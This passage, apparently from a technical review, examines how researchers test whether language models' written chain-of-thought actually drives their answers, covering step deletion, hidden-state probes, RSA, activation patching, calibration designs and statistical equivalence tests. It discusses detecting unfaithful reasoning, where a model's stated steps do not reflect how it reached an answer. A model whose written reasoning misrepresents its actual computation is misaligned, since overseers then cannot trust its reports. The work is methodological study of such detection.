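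In the version of the data they used, 69% of the unfaithful chains ended in wrong answers. The original paper's counts give 52%, because the labels changed between versions. It is therefore more certain that the methods work differently well on correct and wrong answers than exactly what share of unfaithful chains end in wrong ones.

Removing steps did worse than chance on correct answers because the method counts an answer that stays the same after a step is deleted as a sign of unfaithfulness. A model that has solved a problem properly can often work out the missing step again, while one that has built its chain around a particular answer may need the text more. Among chains with correct answers, the average score for dependence on the steps was 0.23 for faithful chains and 0.41 for unfaithful ones. Among those with wrong answers, the averages were 0.37 and 0.40, so the score barely separated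 the two groups.

This is a failure to detect unfaithfulness, and it doesn't show that the score measures causal reliance badly.

The team also trained probes on hidden states from unfaithful chains it had generated, and tested them on the human-labelled chains. Probes were easy to train on chains that models had been instructed to write to justify a given answer, but these probes didn't work on the labelled chains. Probes trained on maths answers that changed after a hint the chain didn't mention did slightly better than chance on Llama's wrong answers (0.62), but not on Qwen's. So a probe that works on artificial cases may not work on chains that models write normally.

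### Keeping only correct answers

Many studies, including that of Ye and colleagues, score only the problems that a model answers correctly. This leaves out the cases where detection is hardest, and it can also change the average. Let $A$ be 1 if the answer changes as predicted after an alteration and 0 otherwise, and let $C$ be 1 if the original answer was correct. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, show that the average among correct answers differs from the overall average by

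$$\Delta = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A, C)}{P(C=1)}.$$

The formula needs no assumptions about the model. If the problems the model gets right are also the ones where it follows alterations, the covariance is positive and the selected average is too high. GLM-5.3's rate of following alterations was 50.7% on all 1,000 arithmetic problems and 58.1% on those it had answered correctly. The gap was positive in all four models that made errors, but clearly above zero in only two.

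These gaps may be larger or smaller in tests on chains. Pan and Pan presented each altered problem as a new task instead of editing a step the model had written, so $A$ mostly measures whether the model could solve a similar problem. A model that solves one version will often solve the other.

They recommend scoring every chain for which the tester knows the predicted answer, even if the original chain is wrong. For example, if the model writes "16-3-4=10" and answers 20, the tester can change the 10 to 11 and expect 22. A controlled test can still reasonably use only questions that the model reliably gets right, but the result then applies only to such questions.

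### RSA and directness remain uncalibrated

No published study seems to have tested RSA or directness on chains where the model's reliance on the steps was known. Ye and colleagues applied both measures without knowing how much the model relied on the chains, so their results can't show whether either measure works.

The closest work on similarity scores compares whole models. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) checked several scores against known differences in how models behave. CKA, which is related to RSA, did not track errors on unfamiliar data well, possibly because it depends mostly on the directions with the most variation. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) reports that no score did well on all the tests in a later benchmark.

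Some detectors learn from hidden states. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) describes one that tracks these states across layers and along the chain to predict whether the chain is faithful. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) tests another on the human labels from FaithCoT-Bench. A trained detector can use any feature that predicts the labels, so its success would not validate a fixed formula such as directness.

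### A minimal calibration

The box problems can supply a task that requires the chain and one that makes it useless, with almost the same text. The procedure needs an open model that tracks the boxes reliably:

1. Generate 1,000 problems with eight swaps and have the model write the arrangement after each swap.
2. Replace the arrangement at step 5 with another valid one, and let the model write steps 6 to 8 again. For the clean version, let it rewrite the same steps after the original step 5.
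3. After step 8, ask either "Which letter is in box 2 now?" or "Which letter was in box 2 at the start?", and force an answer.
4. Apply every measure to the clean and altered versions under both questions.

The tester should choose the box so that the altered step leads to a different final letter. The question about "now" requires the chain, while the problem itself contains the answer to the question about the start. The tester can check this by asking both questions without any steps. Accuracy should be near 25%, the guessing rate, for "now" and near 100% for the start.

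The separation is the AUROC between the scores on the two questions, with ties counted as half. If the alteration changes 95% of the answers about "now" and 2% of the answers about the start, the separation is 0.965. For the logit margin and the distance between paths, the tester can compare the scores of individual problems. RSA gives one score for a whole set, so the tester can split the problems into 20 sets of 50 and compare the sets.

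Because the question comes after the chain, the hidden states in the chain are identical whichever question is asked. Directness along the chain, or RSA at any token within it, must therefore have a separation of 0.5, even though the altered step controls the answer to one question and is irrelevant to the other. RSA and the distance between paths can separate the two cases only if the tester measures them after the question.

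Repeating the calibration with the question at the beginning is a fairer test of directness, because the model can then process the same steps differently depending on the question. The tester should also randomize which problems go with which question, so that a difference in the problems isn't mistaken for a difference in reliance.

If alterations easily disrupt the model, an altered chain may affect even its answers about the start. To create a case with exactly zero reliance on the chain, the tester can block all attention from later tokens to the chain. The altered step then can't affect the answer, so any effect that a measure still shows is a false positive.

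## What disagreements between the measures indicate

Measures that pass a calibration will still sometimes disagree about the same altered step. The answer may change while RSA stays near 1, or the hidden states may change while the answer stays at 18. How to interpret the disagreement depends on what each measure should show if the model relies on the step.

### Does reliance have to show in every measure?

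Ye and colleagues assume that altering a step changes both the answer and the hidden states if the model relies on that step, but changes at most the answer if the step is decorative.

A model can rely on its chain-of-thought steps without these measures showing it. Mirroring each hidden state along the direction that separates the two answers can change every answer while RSA stays at 1, even with correlation distance. Directness can also stay the same when the path of hidden states leads somewhere else. Some hidden state must change whenever the answer does, so finding such a change doesn't distinguish steps the model relies on from decorative ones.

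Suppose the tester changes only the step, and the answer goes from 18 to 22. Nothing else differed between the runs, so the step caused the change, and the result can't be evidence that the step is decorative in the sense of having no causal effect. The result doesn't show how the step affected the answer, though. The model may have multiplied the altered number by 2, copied a number that appeared near the answer, or made an error because the text was odd. It may also have ignored the step in the original run and used it only after the alteration.

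A tester who records only one answer's probability can easily miss a route by which a hint affects the answer. In Zaman and Srivastava's experiments with hints, some chains worked mainly by making the other options less likely. The effect through the chain exceeded the direct effect more often when measured by the fall in the other options' probabilities than by the rise in the hinted option's probability.

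Ye and colleagues also count opposite results as support, so neither result could count against their account. In their methods section, they say that a joint decline in NLDD, RSA and directness validates the reasoning horizon. They then report that RSA and directness are stable beyond the horizon, and interpret this as showing that models represent more information than they use.

If the model relies on the altered value, we should expect only that hidden states at some layer, somewhere between the step and the answer, carry that value, and that replacing them changes the answer. RSA and directness might not detect this.

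### Six patterns

| Pattern | What it suggests | Other explanations | Test that helps decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer, RSA and path all change | The model relies on the step | Odd text damaged the computation | Alter an irrelevant number; look for the predicted answer |
| Only the answer changes | The effect is superficial | A small shift towards the new answer; wrong layer; copying of the last number | Patch the step at several layers |
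| Hidden states change, the answer doesn't | The model doesn't use the information | Another step supplies it; the model silently corrected the error | Weaken the other steps |
| Nothing changes | The step is decorative | The edit didn't register | Probe for the altered value |
| Confidence rises | The chain was a distraction | The later steps are missing; the edit removed something harmful | Cut the chain without altering it |
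| A probe succeeds, the model fails | The model has knowledge it doesn't use | The probe learned the task; the answer had the wrong format | Read raw answers; run a control task |

"Change" here means a larger change than a paraphrase or an irrelevant edit produces, because almost any edit alters the later hidden states slightly.

### When the answer changes

If all the measures change together, the natural explanation is that the model relies on the altered step, but text that merely confuses the model would produce the same pattern. Suppose altering a relevant number leads to the predicted answer in 60 of 100 problems and to some other wrong answer in 10, while altering an irrelevant number leads to the predicted answer in 3 and to some other wrong answer in 12. Confusion can then explain the other wrong answers, but not the 57 additional cases in which the model gives the predicted answer.

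If only the answer changes, the summaries of the hidden states may not reflect a small but important movement. Suppose the final states of different problems are typically 60 units apart, and the alteration moves one of them by 4 units in the direction that separates "18" from "22". If each unit reduces the margin between the two answers by 1.5 logits, the margin falls by 6 logits, which is enough to flip many answers. If the movement is also at right angles to the line between two problems, their distance grows only from 60 to about 60.1, so RSA would barely change.

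The tester may also have measured the wrong layer. Activations in a middle layer at the colon in "Answer:" can look unchanged if attention brings in the altered value only in later layers. Patching in the step's activations from a donor run where the value is 8, at several layers, shows whether later tokens use the step's content and roughly at which layers they read it.

The model's answer helps distinguish calculation from copying. If the model answers 16, it multiplied the patched 8 by 2, and if it answers 8, it copied the number. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane ran a similar control on their lookup problems by patching in a name from a different problem that was absent from the current prompt. The model answered with that name in only 1% to 15% of cases, so direct copying can't explain most of their 77% success rate.

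### When the answer stays the same

Hidden states often change without the answer changing, because chains repeat information. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) describes four kinds of intervention on single steps that leave the rest of the chain intact. The vast majority of these interventions had no meaningful effect on the answer, which the paper attributes to redundancy. It also measured how much the hidden states of later steps changed, but lists these experiments among its negative results.

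A redundant step should start to matter when the other steps become less reliable. Zhao and colleagues' True-Thinking Score therefore tests each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with errors in them. The second test seems to add information. Steering vectors built from the full score changed more answers on MATH than vectors built only from the test with intact earlier steps, with 38% versus 10% in one steering test and 62.5% versus 41.6% in the other.

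Silent correction is harder to recognise. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, altered one step, deleted everything after it and let the model write the rest. Two of their models are ones that Ye and colleagues also tested on GSM8K, apparently with the opposite result:

| Model | Right answer, no comment | Right answer, open correction | Wrong answer | NLDD (Ye and colleagues) |
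|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% | 61.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.7% | 7.8% | 12.4% | 96.7 |

NLDD indicates that both models depend heavily on their chains, but they nearly always recovered when they could keep writing. Much of this disagreement comes from when the effect was measured. Ye and colleagues measured the margin right after the corrupted step, before the model could write anything more, while Jia and Mu's models could redo the calculation in new text.

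Jia and Mu's conclusion that the written chain is decorative on easy tasks is too strong, because the text the model writes after an edit is itself a chain of thought. Llama 3.1 8B solves only about 9% of GSM8K problems without one, so it is unlikely to have worked out most of these answers silently. The edits may also have been too weak. One of them swaps an operator but leaves the result unchanged, so "16-3-4=9" becomes "16+3-4=9". A model that takes the 9 from the text will still give the correct answer, 18.

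To test for silent correction, the tester can stop all tokens after the altered step from attending to the question. The text after the step must then supply any other information the model needs, such as the price in "She sells these at \$2 each, so she makes \$". If the model answered 18 without the block and 22 with it, the 18 probably came from the numbers in the question. If it still answers 18, the result is ambiguous, because the hidden states within the step also hold information from the question. The tester also needs to run the clean chain with the same block as a baseline.

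Testers should also be careful about how they sort the responses. Jia and Mu had a language model divide 15,336 recoveries into silent and open ones, and the silent share ranged from 4% to 89% depending on how they worded its instructions. Two people who labelled 500 responses by hand agreed on 97% of them, so the distinction is workable if the instructions define it well.

If neither the answer nor the hidden states change, the step may be decorative or the model may not have picked up the edit. To help tell which, the tester can train a probe on clean chains to read the intermediate result at a later token, then apply it to the altered runs. The written and correct values are both 9 in the clean chains, so training can't show which one the probe reads, but they differ in the altered runs, where the written value is 11. If the probe reads 11, the altered value reached that token but RSA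 and the path measures were too coarse to detect it. A reading of 9 suggests that the model took the value from the question or corrected the altered one. If the probe reads neither, the altered value may never have reached that token, or the model may store it in a form the probe can't read.

Even finding no effect at one token after editing a step is weak evidence that the step plays no causal role. The tester still has to weaken the other steps and check other tokens and layers.

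### When confidence rises

To check whether a negative NLDD, like Gemma's on PrOntoQA, means that the reasoning hindered the model, the tester should also cut the clean chain at the same point. Suppose the margin is 4 after the full clean chain, 7 after a clean chain that stops at step 5, and 6 after one that stops at an altered step 5. NLDD is then -50 because removing the later steps raised the margin by 3, while the error lowered it by only 1.

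Sometimes the edit removes text that was lowering the model's accuracy for reasons unrelated to the reasoning. Garcia replaced the answer line in 300 GSM8K chains with "The calculation above gives the result." Qwen 2.5-7B then answered 27% correctly, and corrupting the last third of the chain raised this to 39%. With the original answer line, the same corruption cut accuracy from 61% to 1%. The improvement therefore probably came from altering the replacement sentence, which was also corrupted, and is little evidence about whether the reasoning was harmful.

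If confidence still rises with matched cuts, the next check is to make an irrelevant edit to the same line. If confidence rises by the same amount after that edit, the content of the step isn't responsible for the rise.

### When a probe succeeds and the model fails

Format is the easiest explanation to check, so the tester should first look at the raw answers and the sign of the margin, and then run a control task for the probe.

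The labels used to train probes also need checking. Jia and Mu trained probes to predict from hidden states whether a model would ignore an altered step, correct it or follow it. With labels from a keyword rule, the probe was 99.9% accurate. With better labels from a language model, a probe using the same features was about 75% accurate, only 8 points above always choosing the most common outcome. The keyword rule's labels partly reflected the type of edit, and the probe had learned to recognise the edit type.

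Even if a probe passes these checks, the model may not use the information. Jia and Mu added a vector along their probe's direction to the hidden states, at several strengths. None of 726 runs that had ignored the error changed behaviour. When they used eight directions at the highest strength, 14 of 57 runs that had followed the error changed. So the probe could read the information, but adding the vectors gave little control over the model's behaviour. This doesn't prove that the model ignores the information, because the vectors may not match how the model uses it. Patching in a state from a run with a different value is a more direct test. In the bracket task, for example, the tester could patch in a state from a chain whose last open bracket is square and check whether the answer changes to a square bracket.

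### Ten invented problems

These patterns occur in individual problems, and averages can hide them. For example, a tester might use ten versions of the egg problem with longer chains. The tester alters one value in each, cuts the clean and altered chains at the same point, and adds the same ending to both. In this example, the margin between the original and the predicted answer is 6 for every clean chain. The tester measures the path distance in a middle layer at the last token and subtracts the paraphrase's distance.

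| Problem | Answer | Fall in margin | Path distance | Follow-up result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicted | 9.0 | 0.35 | Irrelevant edit has no effect |
| 2 | Predicted | 8.0 | 0.30 | Irrelevant edit has no effect |
| 3 | Predicted | 10.0 | 0.40 | Irrelevant edit has no effect |
| 4 | Predicted | 8.5 | 0.02 | Patch at a lower layer gives the predicted answer |
| 5 | Original | 0.5 | 0.30 | Altering a second copy of the value gives the predicted answer |
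| 6 | Original | 0.0 | 0.25 | Altering the second copy has no effect |
| 7 | Original | 0.2 | 0.01 | Probe finds the altered value |
| 8 | Original | -0.1 | 0.00 | Probe finds the original value |
| 9 | Original | -3.0 | 0.10 | Irrelevant edit raises the margin by 3 as well |
| 10 | Other | 4.0 | 0.45 | Irrelevant edit also changes the answer |

The average fall in margin is 3.7 and the average distance is 0.22. Almost none of the ten problems show the moderate reliance on steps that these averages alone might suggest.

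With the follow-up tests included, the results show that the model relied on the written value in problems 1 to 5. The distance measure did not detect this reliance in problem 4, and a second copy of the value masked it in problem 5. In problem 6, the model seems not to need the written value. In problem 7, the altered value arrived but did not affect the answer, and in problem 8 the model recovered the original value from somewhere else. The results for problems 9 and 10 show only that any edit to the line had an effect.

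Five answers changed, so the flip rate is also 50%, but only because two errors happen to cancel. The flip rate includes problem 10, where the edit merely did damage, and leaves out problem 5, where the model did rely on the value.

A tester can check whether two measures agree by correlating them across problems. Here, the correlation between the fall in margin and the distance is 0.45, with a 95% confidence interval from about -0.25 to 0.84. Ten problems are enough to illustrate the method but far too few to show whether the measures agree.

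RSA normally gives one score for a whole set, but it has a version for single problems. For problem $i$, the tester correlates its distances to all the other problems in the clean run with the same distances in the altered run:

$$\mathrm{RSA}_i = \rho\big(\{D_{ij}\}_{j\neq i},\ \{D'_{ij}\}_{j\neq i}\big)$$

Here $\rho$ is the rank correlation, and $D$ and $D'$ are the clean and altered distance tables. With ten problems, each score uses only nine distances, so this version needs a larger set of problems.

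Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's matched results show what pairing adds. Their published figures imply these counts for 851 cases:

| | Patch gives the target | Patch doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Text edit gives the target | 640 | 111 |
| Text edit doesn't | 14 | 86 |

Both tests succeeded on 75% of cases. With overall success rates of 88% and 77%, this overlap could have been anywhere from 65% to 77%. The 111 cases where only the text edit worked are worth examining for patches that were too weak or for a reaction to visible errors in the edited text.

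### Showing that a measure stayed the same

Most dissociations include a claim that something did not change. A high $p$-value can't establish this, and it is the only evidence Ye and colleagues give that RSA stayed stable.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Before the experiment, the tester chooses a margin $\Delta$, the largest change that would be too small to matter. The test then asks whether the data rule out changes beyond it in both directions. If $\bar d$ is the mean change across problems and SE its standard error, the tester can call the measure stable at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin:

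$$-\Delta < \bar d - 1.645\,\mathrm{SE} \quad\text{and}\quad \bar d + 1.645\,\mathrm{SE} < \Delta$$

The value 1.645 applies to large samples. A sensible margin might be half the change in the same measure on a calibration task where the model is known to rely on the step.

Li and colleagues, for example, report a fall of 0.2 percentage points ($p = 0.78$) after corrupting a confabulated step, and call the effect "essentially a null". These numbers imply a standard error of about 0.7 points and a 90% interval from roughly -1.4 to +1.0. The result therefore rules out an average change of two points, which is about the size of the effect at neighbouring steps, but not a change of one point.

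Large effects in opposite directions can average out to nearly zero, as they did there on two of the benchmarks. The tester should run the equivalence test for each task and report how many problems changed by more than the margin.

Confirming stability takes more data than most studies collect. Ye and colleagues, for example, had 100 problems per task. If the RSA change for single problems has a standard deviation of 0.3 and the margin is 0.05, a tester needs about 390 independent problems for a 90% chance of confirming stability when the true change is zero. The real number may be higher because scores for single problems share distances and so aren't independent.

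A significant change in one measure but not another also doesn't establish a dissociation, because the two results may be almost equally strong and fall on either side of the significance threshold. A convincing dissociation needs a clear effect on one measure, a result statistically equivalent to no effect on the other, and calibration evidence that the second measure would have detected reliance.

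### Early steps or late steps?

The largest disagreement between published results is about where in a chain the steps matter most:

| Study | What happens after the intervention | Where the effect is largest |
|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Later steps deleted, margin measured at once | Late: the peaks average 82% of the way through |
| Zhao and colleagues | Later steps deleted, answer forced at once | Later steps score higher on average |
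| Jia and Mu | Later steps deleted, model writes new ones | Early: 33.5% wrong answers after early edits, 27.4% after middle ones, 22.5% after late ones |
| Mehrafarin and colleagues | One hidden state moved into a run without a chain | Early: success falls from 33.6% in the first quarter to 22.0% in the last (Llama) |

*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) also reports that the first step of a long chain has the greatest impact on the conclusion.

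These studies measure different things. When the model must answer immediately, a late step has an advantage because it often contains the answer or a number one operation away from it, while an early step may leave too much work for one pass. Ye and colleagues' result also depends on how they define the horizon. They use the position with the highest average NLDD but exclude the first step, where deleting the rest of the chain would normally cause the largest loss.

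When the model writes new steps, an early error can spread to more of them. Jia and Mu found wrong answers in 19.7% of runs with one or two steps remaining and in 41.0% of runs with nine or more. A late error also comes after several correct steps that the model can return to.

Chain length complicates their comparison. When three or four steps remained after the edit, edits in the middle of the chain caused fewer errors than early or late ones. An edit that leaves three steps is a quarter of the way through a chain of about four steps, but three quarters of the way through a chain of about twelve. The longer chains mostly belong to harder problems, where models follow errors more often. This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend changes when the data are split into groups. Comparisons of edit position should therefore hold the task and chain length fixed.

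Mehrafarin and colleagues instead test whether a single hidden state, patched into a run that had no chain, can start a successful solution. When the state came from the first quarter of Llama's chains, the model wrote out a full solution 21.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for the last quarter. Early states seem to restart the reasoning, while later ones more often produce a bare number. When the team allowed fewer than 25 new tokens, the last quarter recovered the most problems, though only after a search over at least 50 combinations of token and layer. Late states are therefore closer to the answer, even though they are worse at triggering a solution.

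The format of the chain can reverse the result even within one method. In Garcia's tests on GSM8K, where the chain's last line states the answer, Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell from 34% to 32% when the first third of the chain was wrong and to 13% when the last third was wrong. On 60 invented problems, where the chain's first steps extract the key quantities and its last steps don't restate the answer, accuracy fell from 80% to 3% when the first third was wrong and to 70% when the last third was wrong.

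To compare positions fairly, a tester could use chains of equal length and test every altered step twice, once forcing the answer and once letting the model continue. An early step that affects the answer only when the model continues probably acts through the steps after it. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in models trained to write their steps. They altered the hidden state at one step and measured how much the answer probabilities shifted when read out at each later step. At least 60% of the total influence was between neighbouring steps, compared with 33% if it were spread evenly over all 15 pairs of six steps.

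### Commitment in the output and in the hidden states

That study mainly concerns latent reasoning, where a model works through hidden states instead of written steps. Li, Bai and colleagues tested two designs with six latent steps each. Coconut feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input, and CODI is trained to match the hidden states of a model that writes its reasoning. Because latent steps have no text to edit, the team replaced them one at a time with zeros. On GSM8K, this changed 10% to 20% of answers, or more, in several models. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it mostly changed fewer than 10%.

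They also stopped the models after each latent step and decoded an answer. On CommonsenseQA, the models solved most of the problems they ever solved within the first few steps, while on GSM8K the number solved often kept rising up to the sixth. A problem counts as solved once any stop so far has given the right answer, so the number can never fall and lucky guesses raise it. On questions with five options, six independent random guesses would include the right answer 74% of the time.

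The clearest dissociation in the study comes from StrategyQA, the yes-or-no benchmark. The team kept questions on which repeated sampled runs of the same model gave both answers. At each latent step they estimated the probabilities of "yes" and "no", $p_Y$ and $p_N$, and took the smaller of the two as a superposition score:

$$SS = \min(p_Y, p_N)$$

Li, Bai and colleagues scored how evenly a model's support was split between two answers, from 0.5 when both had equal support to close to 0 when one dominated. When they read the probabilities from the model's own output, using a fixed answer template, the score was low from the first step onward. When they used a probe on the hidden states, the score was much higher and dropped only at the last step. They infer that the output leans towards one answer early while the hidden states keep the alternative available.

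A high score may reflect the probe's failure to predict the answer rather than the model representing both answers, since a probe that can't predict the answer will also give each a probability of about 0.5. This is hard to judge because the paper describes the probe in two different ways. In the main text, the probe converts a hidden state into next-token probabilities within a handwritten context, but in the appendix it is a classifier trained separately for each step.

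Coconut doesn't choose a token during its latent steps, so unless the experiment adds randomness there, runs on the same question have identical latent states whether they end in "yes" or "no". A good probe should then give both answers substantial probability, because the model chooses between them only when it writes its answer. The low score from the output may come from a general preference for one word in that template. One could test this by checking whether the output leans towards "yes" on questions that the model usually answers "yes", and towards "no" on the others.

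Patching could show when the model commits to an answer. For each of the six steps, the tester would take the latent state from a question that the model reliably answers "yes" and put it into a run on a question that it reliably answers "no". To control for general disruption, the tester would also patch in states from other "no" questions. If "yes" states from the second step change most answers and "no" states don't, the latent states carry a usable preference well before the probe's score drops.
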